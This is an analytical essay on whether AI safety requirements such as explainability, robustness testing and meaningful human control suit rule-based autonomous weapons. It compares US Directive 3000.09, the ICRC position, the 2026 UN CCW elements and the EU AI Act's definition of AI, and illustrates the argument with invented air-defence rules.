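# Do safety requirements for machine learning fit rule-based autonomous weapons?

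## Hand-written rules, trained models and the requirements placed on them

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly to stop incoming missiles and aircraft. In the older ones, programmers wrote the targeting logic condition by condition. Newer software often gets its logic by fitting a statistical model to examples, a process called training. Over the past ten years, governments and researchers have drawn up many safety requirements for trained models, including explanations of a model's outputs, tests under unusual or hostile conditions, and checks on the training data. Whether such requirements suit a weapon that runs on hand-written rules depends first on how each kind of software reaches a decision.

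Automated air defence predates most of this debate. SAGE, the Cold War computer network for the air defence of North America, at first showed operators which defences could reach an incoming aircraft, and the operators gave the order. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) recounts that SAGE could later send updates straight to the "shooters" with no person in between. In 1956 the US Navy began work on a smaller version for its task forces, and the American military eventually fielded weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

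### How a rule-based weapon decides

In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin (2016) explains that any machine that works on its own has to sense, decide and act. The simplest machines decide using if-then rules. Boulanin's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. A rule-based system is software that works in this general way, with decision logic that people wrote out explicitly.

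An air-defence computer works through more conditions. Imagine one that has to decide whether an object on radar is an incoming missile. The example is only an illustration, and its thresholds are made up. The computer applies the label "missile" if all four of these conditions hold:

- The object flies faster than 300 metres per second.
- It descends faster than 50 metres per second.
- It gives no valid reply to an identification signal, a coded radio query that friendly and civil aircraft answer automatically.
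- It emits radar energy in a frequency band that the programmers stored as typical of missile seekers.

| Object | Speed (m/s) | Descent (m/s) | Valid reply | Seeker-band emission | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving missile | 700 | 200 | No | Yes | Missile |
| Airliner | 240 | 8 | Yes | No | Not a missile |
| Friendly jet in a dive, transponder broken | 320 | 70 | No | Yes | Missile |
| Missile skimming the sea | 280 | 0 | No | Yes | Not a missile |

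The computer gets the first two right. It gets the jet wrong because it cannot distinguish a broken transponder from an enemy's silence, and because the jet's radar happens to fall in the stored band. It misses the sea-skimming missile because the programmers had pictured missiles that dive. An engineer could find the cause of either mistake in minutes by reading the conditions afterwards. The fault would be in the conditions the programmers chose, since the software applied them exactly as written.

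Hand-written logic can be more elaborate than a list of thresholds. Boulanin describes control software that compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves a goal. The homing function of the European Meteor missile does this when it looks for the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. Programmers can also write in random choices, so that the same input leads to different behaviour, although Boulanin notes that this is rare in safety-critical systems. So hand-written logic does not guarantee that a weapon's behaviour is easy to predict.

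### How a trained model does the same job

A learned system gets its decision logic from data. To build one for the same job, engineers would collect thousands of recorded radar tracks, and people would label each one "missile" or "not a missile". A training program would start with arbitrary weights for the four measurements, compare its predictions with the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It would repeat this until the errors stopped shrinking, so nobody would set a figure such as 300 metres per second by hand.

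Suppose that training ends with the following weights, which are again invented:

score = −12 + 0.02 × speed + 0.03 × descent + 3 (if no valid reply) + 4 (if seeker-band emission)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the object is a missile. The diving missile gets a probability above 0.999 and the airliner about 0.001. The friendly jet gets 0.97 and the sea-skimming missile 0.65.

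If the weapon engages everything above 0.9, the model makes the same two mistakes as the rules. With a cutoff of 0.6, the weapon stops the sea-skimming missile but still shoots down the jet. No cutoff gets both right, because the jet scores higher than the missile. A programmer who found this fault in the hand-written rules could rewrite a condition. To correct the model, engineers need other training examples, more measurements or a different type of model, and each retraining can cause errors on objects that the model used to classify correctly.

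The model's performance also depends on how closely its training examples resemble the place where the weapon operates. Engineers call a mismatch "distribution shift". In an April 2026 paper on AI in warfare, the US policy group ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. Rule-based systems can also encounter unexpected situations, as in the sea-skimming missile example. ARI argues for treating trained models separately because their performance degrades unpredictably and without warning, and because nobody can look up the rule that failed.

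Training can produce an opaque model, but only if the model is large. The invented model has five numbers, and anyone who can read the four rules can read those. A model that classifies images may have millions of weights, each of which means little to a reader on its own.

### Why most modern systems are hybrids

The cutoff of 0.9 is itself a hand-written rule, because people chose it and can change it without retraining the model. When engineers connect the hypothetical model to a launcher, they build a hybrid system that combines trained and hand-written parts.

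Most modern weapons that contain a trained model use it as a classifier whose output feeds hand-written engagement rules. It is very hard to write rules for what a tank looks like from every angle and in every light, and Boulanin found machine learning very useful for this kind of perception. A boundary on a map, a time limit or a list of permitted target types is easy to write by hand and easy to check. A requirement may therefore suit the classifier but make little sense for the rules, or the other way round.

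Whether the hand-written part counts as "artificial intelligence" depends on the definition. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, advice to the US Secretary of Defense from October 2019, used a broad definition that included symbolic logic, expert systems (older programs that run on hand-coded knowledge), machine learning and hybrids. The Board wanted a term that matched what the Pentagon had built over the previous 40 years. Some later AI rules use a narrower definition, which can exclude a weapon because of how its software was written.

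### The main weapons in service

Phalanx is a ship's gun that, according to the U.S. Navy, does its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Aegis is a warship's command and weapons-control system that can track more than 100 targets at once and, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, covers everything "from detection to kill". Patriot, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and dives onto a radar whose signal matches one in its memory.

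Such weapons are common. Boulanin counted at least 30 countries with automated missile and rocket defences, a type in use since the 1980s. They match sensor readings against a target profile, a general description such as a radar signal, a heat pattern or a speed. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, states that autonomous weapons "may, but need not" rely on AI. According to the paper, forces use most of them only where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

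The evidence that the four examples run on hand-written rules is reasonable but second-hand. ARI describes the code in Aegis and Patriot as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes", quoting a 2023 article in the trade publication Breaking Defense. The Defense Innovation Board listed two cancelled American drones of the Harpy type among weapons that are autonomous "without AI", even though it defined AI broadly. Militaries do not publish the code, and an upgrade could add a trained component to any of these systems.

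### Where the three requirements came from

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not machines, effectively determine the use of force. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, put it forward in *Killer Robots* (April 2013) in response to a contradiction in UK policy. A minister had promised that weapons would always be under human control, but according to a 2011 note on military doctrine, an aircraft that fired based on its own sensors could be entirely legal. Article 36 wanted control "over individual attacks" and named three elements. The people in charge must have information, including why a system has proposed a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

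The group Article 36 worried chiefly about future weapons, but it also pointed out that Phalanx and SMArt 155, a German artillery shell that senses its own target, already attacked based on sensor readings. It wrote that those who defend the legality of these weapons rely on the operator's understanding of what the sensor reacts to and on limits to where and how long it runs, an argument that did not involve machine learning.

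In November 2013, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) raised the question at the UN forum that negotiates limits on particular weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" caught on, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to leave out the last three words, so that the phrase could refer to control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The choice matters a great deal for Phalanx, because a crew that switches the gun on and off controls the weapon but hardly controls each burst of fire.

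A 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted by the Defense Innovation Board, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was written when fielded autonomous systems were largely hand-coded.

Explainability is the degree to which a given person can learn why a system produced a given output. It became a standard demand with machine learning. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, offered funding for new machine-learning techniques whose results users could understand. DARPA attributed the problem partly to AI's success. Early programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could produce a trace of their steps from which to build an explanation. Trained models then proved more effective but harder to explain. Researchers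 were asking for explanations long before deep learning, and the call cites work on explaining symbolic programs from as early as 1975. Article 36's demand for the reason behind a proposed target also came three years before DARPA's programme.

Robustness testing checks whether a system still behaves acceptably under unusual, degraded or hostile conditions. Engineers tested weapons this way before anyone trained a model, but robustness now gets more attention because of odd results with neural networks. Boulanin cites an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for a person to see, and image-recognition software labelled it a library. Other researchers produced images that are meaningless to people but that software classified as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board wrote that testing for older systems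 was well established, mathematically and institutionally, while testing for newer machine learning still involved open research questions.

Both demands then entered defence policy through lists of AI principles, and the wording changed in the process. The Board proposed five principles, and the Pentagon adopted an edited version in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* sets out that version. NATO agreed on six principles in its 2021 AI strategy.

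| Source | On understanding the system | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | "Traceable": technical experts have an appropriate understanding of it | "safety, security, and robustness" |
| Department of Defense, 2020 | "Traceable": relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of it | "safety, security and effectiveness" |
| NATO, 2021 | "Explainability and Traceability": it is appropriately understandable and transparent | "safety, security, and robustness" |

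The five American principles of 2020 contain neither "explainability" nor "robustness", though they come close to both in substance. NATO used both words in its six principles, which it restated in a later strategy. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* does, however, call for technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel".

### What it means for a requirement to fit

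When someone applies one of these requirements to a rule-based weapon, there are four possible outcomes.

- The requirement applies unchanged. A tester can feed garbled identification replies to the four rules or to the trained model, and in both cases wants to know whether a friendly aircraft survives.
- It applies in altered form. A Phalanx crew cannot approve every burst, so human control has to mean control over when and where the gun is active.
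- It has nothing to apply to. ARI wants the makers of military AI to report representative training data before they win a contract, and the four rules have no training data.
- People can meet it on paper while the danger remains. The four rules yield a complete explanation of why the computer labelled the friendly jet a missile, and the jet is lost anyway.

Like that explanation, human supervision can satisfy a requirement without protecting anyone. An officer who has to approve each engagement, with a few seconds to decide and a screen that shows the word "missile", may press the button every time. ARI argues that short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exclusion for time-critical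 defensive systems. That exclusion would presumably exempt Phalanx, one of the oldest hand-coded weapons in service.

The line between "altered form" and "nothing to apply to" is open to dispute in the case of data bias. NATO's sixth principle calls for steps against unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. The invented rules have no data set, but somebody chose the threshold of 300 metres per second, probably after looking at records of past flights. If those records held few sea-skimming missiles, the threshold has the same weakness against such missiles that a model trained on the records would have. The Defense Innovation Board also acknowledged that systems outside machine learning had depended on data and could suffer from biased inputs. If the principle is read as a check on training sets, it has nothing to apply to in a rule-based weapon, but it does apply if it is read as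 a duty to account for the evidence behind each threshold.

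## Weapons rules that define a system by what it does

A safety requirement binds a hand-coded weapon only if the rule that contains it covers such weapons. A rule with a function-based definition covers a system because of what it does, while one with a technique-based definition, which is roughly the approach of the EU's AI Act, covers a system because of how its software was made or how it works. The main rules on autonomous weapons are function-based, so they cover Phalanx as well as a drone that finds its targets with a neural network. The type of software matters in a few later clauses of these texts, which presuppose a trained model.

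### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's definition covered weapons that need no "further intervention by a human operator" after activation. Its replacement, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human". Sari (2026), in a legal working paper on target selection, notes that the decision still belongs to a human because the directive defines an operator as a person.

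Neither definition mentions software. Under the directive, selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and the four if-then conditions in the air-defence example do that as fully as a trained classifier. A weapon that can fire without further input is also still autonomous when a crew member watches it and can stop it.

The directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still track possible targets, rank them, decide when to fire and guide the missile to the target. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.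 The same missile can therefore fall into different categories depending on how crews plan to use it.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber weapons. Excluding mines is odd if weapons are defined by what they do, because a weight-triggered landmine is about the simplest rule-based weapon, and nobody intervenes between its activation and the explosion. Mines are probably excluded because separate treaties restrict them.

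The 2023 revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a new working group and a list of ethical principles, but no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

By default, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The directive waives this review for four groups of weapons:

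- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that fire at equipment in order to defend a crewed vehicle, a ship or an occupied base against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers.
- Supervised weapons that fire at equipment in order to defend drones and other uncrewed craft on operations.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

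Phalanx fits the second group when it defends a crewed ship. A Patriot battery that guards a base also fits if an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement. A Harpy-type munition fits none of the groups, because it attacks on its own and does not defend anything nearby. The Pentagon would have to put such a weapon through both reviews unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense granted a waiver for urgent military need.

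The defensive exemptions can reasonably be defended on the grounds that these weapons protect people who might otherwise die within seconds, and that forces have decades of experience with them. But an aircraft with a pilot inside is still equipment, and Patriot was in a defensive role when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

None of the four exemptions depends on the software. If a navy installed a new close-in gun with a neural network on a crewed ship, the gun would be exempt from the senior review, just as Phalanx is. It would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including tests and a legal review, and commanders would need new approval to use it in a different role.

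A modified version of a weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved. Replacing hand-written recognition rules with a trained classifier would probably qualify. A ship's gun would not need senior review after the same replacement, because its role exempts it. Engineers would have to test the new classifier, but the senior officials who examine other novel weapons might never see it.

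### Duties for every weapon and extra duties for AI

Most of the directive's safety duties apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The directive's call for explainable technologies and data sources also covers hand-coded weapons.

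Some of the testing language suits hand-written software better than trained models. The directive has testers work with "operating states", which describe a system's status, and a state transition matrix, which sets out how the system can move between them. A close-in gun might have states for searching, tracking, firing and holding fire. Its programmers can list every permitted transition, and a change to the list may oblige testers to examine the whole weapon again. Retraining a classifier can change which objects the gun tracks without changing the matrix, so testers would have to catch the difference under the directive's broader duty to test any later change.

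The directive adds duties for weapons with "AI capabilities". Testers have to show that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms "on new input data". Developers have to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles, one of which calls for steps against unintended bias. The robustness requirement adds little for a hand-coded weapon, since the general duties already cover failures and enemy countermeasures. Only a trained model can literally be reprogrammed on new data. The nearest equivalent for hand-written rules is a check in the senior review that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This check applies to any kind of software.

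It is unclear which older weapons these extra duties apply to, because the glossary spells out the abbreviation "AI" without defining it. A hand-coded air-defence computer might count as AI under the Defense Innovation Board's broad definition, but under a narrower one it would be subject only to the general duties. The missing definition also affects the division of work inside the Pentagon, where one office oversees testable requirements for "all non-AI elements" of a weapon and another issues guidance on testing AI. In a hybrid weapon, the classifier and the engagement rules could come under different guidance, although many dangerous errors would arise from how the two interact.

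### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also defines autonomous weapons by function, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. They therefore "may, but need not" rely on AI, as the ICRC notes. Its main worry is that the person who activates such a weapon does not choose the specific target and does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Hand-written rules do not remove this problem, because a crew that launches a radar-seeking munition can know its matching rule exactly and still not know whose radar will turn on.

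Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting all others. The first ban concerns a weapon's effects rather than the opacity of its model. It could cover a weapon whose workings are fully understood if its users released it over a large area for a long time and had no idea what would match its target profile there.

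### What the UN text covers

UN negotiators also started from what a system does. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). States could base a treaty on the elements, which are not a treaty themselves.

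The definition, which diplomats call a characterization, changed several times in the last year of talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from 18 December, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 draft, in which only the components were "functionally integrated". By the last day of talks, the characterization was in paragraph 25 and depended on the words "is capable of".

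Before the group adopted the report that evening, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how members had understood the paragraph. The United Nations transcript of his statement is unofficial and was produced by speech-recognition software, but its meaning is clear. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them.

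Under either proposal, a government could have argued that a gun's main function is to protect a ship, or that engineers designed a missile for targets chosen in advance and added its autonomous mode later. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ireland had warned of such a loophole in a debate earlier in the week. Nigeria, an observer, supported the draft paragraph in the same debate because it was "technologically neutral".

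The harder dispute was about weapons whose operator has already chosen what to attack. The draft paragraph first kept a weapon within the characterization even if a person has set the kind of target. It then excluded weapons that engage a target or a "specific group of targets" that people have determined. Brazil, Ireland and others saw a gap here, because an operator's assessment goes out of date as a weapon flies further and for longer. Bangladesh and the ICRC preferred "a group of specific targets", because a "specific group" might let a machine pick individual objects within a broad category.

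The Chair kept his wording but recorded a narrow meaning for "specific group". It is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if the weapon chooses objects from a category or class. The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same line between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. However, the directive's line depends partly on what users intend, and the UN's on what the system can do.

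Delegations also argued about the word "lethal". South Korea suggested adding lethal force to the paragraph's opening words. Panama objected that humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. The Chair's recorded understanding is that the definition includes any weapon with the relevant capability, whatever the effects of a particular use. This matters for older weapons such as Phalanx and Harpy, which target objects that may or may not have people inside or nearby.

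Read with the Chair's explanation, the two texts would sort four familiar kinds of weapon as follows.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | UN characterization |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a crewed ship | Autonomous, no senior review | Covered |
| Munition that attacks any radar of a stored type | Autonomous, senior review | Covered |
| Mine | Outside the directive | Open to argument |
| Drone locked onto a target that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not covered, if it cannot select targets itself |

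The gun and the radar-seeking munition are clear cases, since both choose objects from a class. Whether a mine fits the definition depends on what "identify" and "select" mean. A pressure plate reacts to weight and hardly identifies anything, but a sea mine that compares a ship's sound with a stored pattern does roughly what Harpy does with radar signals. The December draft allowed for excluding certain types of system later, and mines would be an obvious candidate.

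The drone is a clear case only if it has no other mode. Suppose its software can also search for vehicles on its own, but the operator leaves this function off. The drone is still capable of selecting targets, so the UN characterization would seem to cover it. The directive would require a senior review if the Pentagon intended to use the autonomous mode, but might not if nobody intended to use it. A software update could add such a function without visibly changing the drone.

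### The UN requirements, one by one

The elements also contain requirements for weapons within the characterization. The December 2025 draft gives a good idea of them, but negotiators later deleted some paragraphs and reworded others, so the adopted wording may differ. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* has the transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after the adoption, where the Chair summarised the final report. The summary covers the same main subjects as the draft: human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and responsibility.

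The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the use of autonomous weapons. The term "context-appropriate" allows the altered form of this requirement that a close-in gun needs, because a navy could argue that for such a gun it is enough for people to decide when and where it is active and to be able to switch it off.

Another clause prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. This applies unchanged to hand-coded weapons, but knowing the code is only part of anticipating and limiting their effects. Anyone who has read the four air-defence conditions can state exactly what the computer will fire at, but cannot tell from them whether a friendly jet with a broken transponder will be in the air that day. Users of a trained model face the same uncertainty about the surroundings,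 and they also cannot state exactly what the model reacts to.

The draft called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements to keep effects predictable. These limits suit both rule-based and machine-learning software, because even in a weapon with a trained classifier, the code that enforces the area and time limits would normally be hand-written. But the cap on engagements is awkward for a close-in gun, because it could leave a ship defenceless halfway through a large attack. A navy would have to rely on the other limits.

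The December draft also required that a weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Real-time learning means that a model keeps training while in use. Hand-written rules do not do this, and neither does a trained model with weights frozen before deployment, so the words about learning apply to neither.

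The rest of the clause still applies to hand-written rules. A programmer could write a rule that doubles a munition's search area after ten minutes without a target, and the munition would then change its own mission without any learning. On the last day, Turkey put on record its interpretation that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. On that reading, the larger search area is acceptable if the commander knew of the rule and approved it.

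The duty to test weapons in realistic simulations applies to any software, though testers will use different methods for different kinds of software. The draft also called for a legal check on modifications with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It was sensible to measure a modification by its impact, because editing one threshold may expose a whole class of aircraft to attack, while retraining can alter every weight in a model and barely change its behaviour.

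Under the draft, states were to prevent and reduce "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". The clause doesn't mention AI models, and the word "including" suggests that the duty covers more than data sets. This supports the broader of the two readings of NATO's bias principle, in which the principle also covers hand-written thresholds.

The clause on automation bias is about people, so it applies regardless of the type of software. A crew that has seen a hand-coded system label hundreds of objects correctly has good reason to trust its next label, even if that label is wrong. Under the draft, states were expected to prevent and reduce this tendency "as much as possible", but no method was prescribed.

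The December draft required that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. It did not use the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, which are common in lists of AI principles. Delegations disagreed over vocabulary until the end. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair acknowledged that paragraph 39 of the revised draft used terms that some delegations did not accept as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He kept the terms and added text to explain them. He also weakened the paragraph's main duty from ensuring an understanding to ensuring that understanding was possible. The same day, Armenia welcomed the safeguards on "reliability and bias". The Chair's later summary of the adopted report uses none of the four words and mentions only a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

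All four ideas would apply to hand-coded weapons, though some would take more work than others. Reliability means the same thing for any machine. Traceability is easier with rules, because a log can record which conditions an object met, whereas a trained model's log records the inputs and the score but little about the reasons. A short list of rules takes almost no extra work to explain. Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the code.

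### Disagreement about the UN text

Consensus was uncertain until the last day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that diplomats doubted whether the group would agree. The day before, the US delegate had been fairly positive about the revised draft's overall approach. The delegate mainly wanted the text to state existing law accurately and mark clearly whatever was not law, since countries belong to different treaties.

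Turkey joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It stated that the elements create no new obligations, that references to human judgement and control do not demand constant direct control, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. It added that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code, which contains the logic of a hand-coded weapon, or training data, which shapes a learned one. Under this reservation, a government could promise traceability but withhold both from outsiders, so other governments could not verify the promise.

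After the adoption, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Its delegate described the subject as weapons that use artificial intelligence technologies. Portugal, which supported the text, had defended it by pointing to gaps in the rules for AI and automation. But the December draft does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". If governments write the elements into national policy as "AI rules", they may overlook the hand-coded weapons that the characterization covers.

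Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted states to begin negotiating a treaty based on the elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states in favour of such negotiations in August, 66 of them parties to the convention. The group itself recommended that the Review Conference, which it expected to meet in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The consensus requirement allows any party to block a treaty mandate.

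### The American rules under revision

The US Congress and the White House both took up autonomous weapons in June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's review process into law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls the draft the committee's first attempt to regulate the field.

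The committee's draft covers both autonomous weapons and military AI, and most of its requirements suit hand-coded systems. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The Pentagon would have to collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository, which would help with faulty thresholds as much as faulty models. Weapons would also have to record their "target selection data and logic". A hand-coded weapon's logic is its program, which investigators can replay, whereas the equivalent record for a large neural network is a list of weights from which a reader can learn little.

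The draft's requirement for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control is harder to apply to a close-in gun. Engineers can easily add a manual mode, but a sailor who takes over with a missile seconds away is unlikely to hit it, so the gun would meet the requirement without making the ship safer. The Pentagon's testing office would have to judge whether weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, while the department's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds.

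On 5 June, a few days before the committee finished, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to have it reviewed every year to keep up with AI. The memorandum's general policy is to adopt AI faster while making sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones, which is also a useful test for hand-written rules. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, is difficult with a trained model, whereas programmers do this with hand-written rules whenever they write a condition.

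Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the coming update would balance rapid adoption against the danger that enemies manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly forces or civilians. An enemy could also do this to a hand-coded weapon, for instance by imitating the radar signal stored in its memory.

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured updating the directive's definitions over starting afresh. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) called for a wider definition that treats targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because such software can combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike while a separate drone or missile delivers the force. The think tank attributes this arrangement to advances in AI, but SAGE already linked computers to distant "shooters" during the Cold War. A function-based definition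 can cover both systems if it includes the whole chain from sensor to weapon.

NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, whereas Directive 3000.09 has always defined the weapons it covers by their autonomy. If an update kept the directive's definition and added duties for AI, Phalanx and similar weapons would remain covered. If it used the statutory definition to set the directive's scope, hand-coded weapons would be covered only if hand-written rules count as AI.

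## AI rules that define a system by how its software works

Lawmakers and officials disagree about whether software that follows hand-written rules counts as artificial intelligence. EU law mostly excludes it, a 2019 US statute arguably includes it, and defence ministries have used definitions too loose to settle the question. Whether a requirement drafted for "AI" applies to a weapon such as Phalanx therefore depends on the definition used.

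### The European definition

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may keep learning after deployment but does not have to. On its own, this wording could cover the four air-defence conditions in the invented example, since they turn radar measurements into the label "missile".

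According to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, the definition of AI should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the same passage counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI techniques alongside machine learning. Programs that use these approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded, so people may have written every rule in them too.

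In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission uses examples to try to distinguish AI systems from other software. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

- A database filter that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month is not AI, because it follows "fixed human-programmed rules".
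- A chess program is not AI if it searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula that people wrote.
- An early expert system for medical diagnosis is AI. It applies the encoded knowledge of doctors to a patient's symptoms.
- A spam filter is AI if engineers trained it on emails that people had labelled.

The four conditions most resemble the database filter, so they probably fall outside the definition. Real air-defence software is harder to classify. If programmers add one rule that any object outside the civil air routes without a valid reply is hostile, and another that the gun first engages hostile objects on course for the ship, the program uses its first conclusion to reach a second. Logicians call this chaining, and the European Commission lists it among the operations of logic-based AI. The list also includes "matching". Harpy matches radar signals against its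 memory, but a database filter also matches records against a criterion. The guidelines are inconsistent about medical software too. One passage treats early diagnostic expert systems as AI, while another mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

The European Commission's guidelines also exclude some trained software from the definition, including certain uses of "linear or logistic regression methods", because the Commission says they do not go beyond basic data processing. The invented model's formula makes it a logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. But the passage is mainly about software that speeds up or approximates other calculations, and a missile classifier is more like the trained spam filter. The model is therefore probably AI, though a company that wanted to avoid the label could cite the passage.

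The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left it unchanged. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the package postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The EU Act does not govern weapons

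None of these duties apply to a missile or a naval gun. According to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, negotiators decided late in the talks to exclude AI that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers ministries and private companies alike. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, lawmakers justified it partly on the grounds that international law already governs defence policy.

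The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sold its aircraft classifier to both a navy and a civil airport, the exemption would not cover the airport's copy. The company might still have few duties, because most AI systems fall outside the Act's regulated categories. Verfassungsblog also points out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not.

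The Act is still useful for thinking about weapons because its drafters had to decide in detail which software counts as AI. But a defence ministry that borrowed the definition for its own rules would also take over its uncertainty about expert systems, chaining and regression.

### The OECD and American definitions

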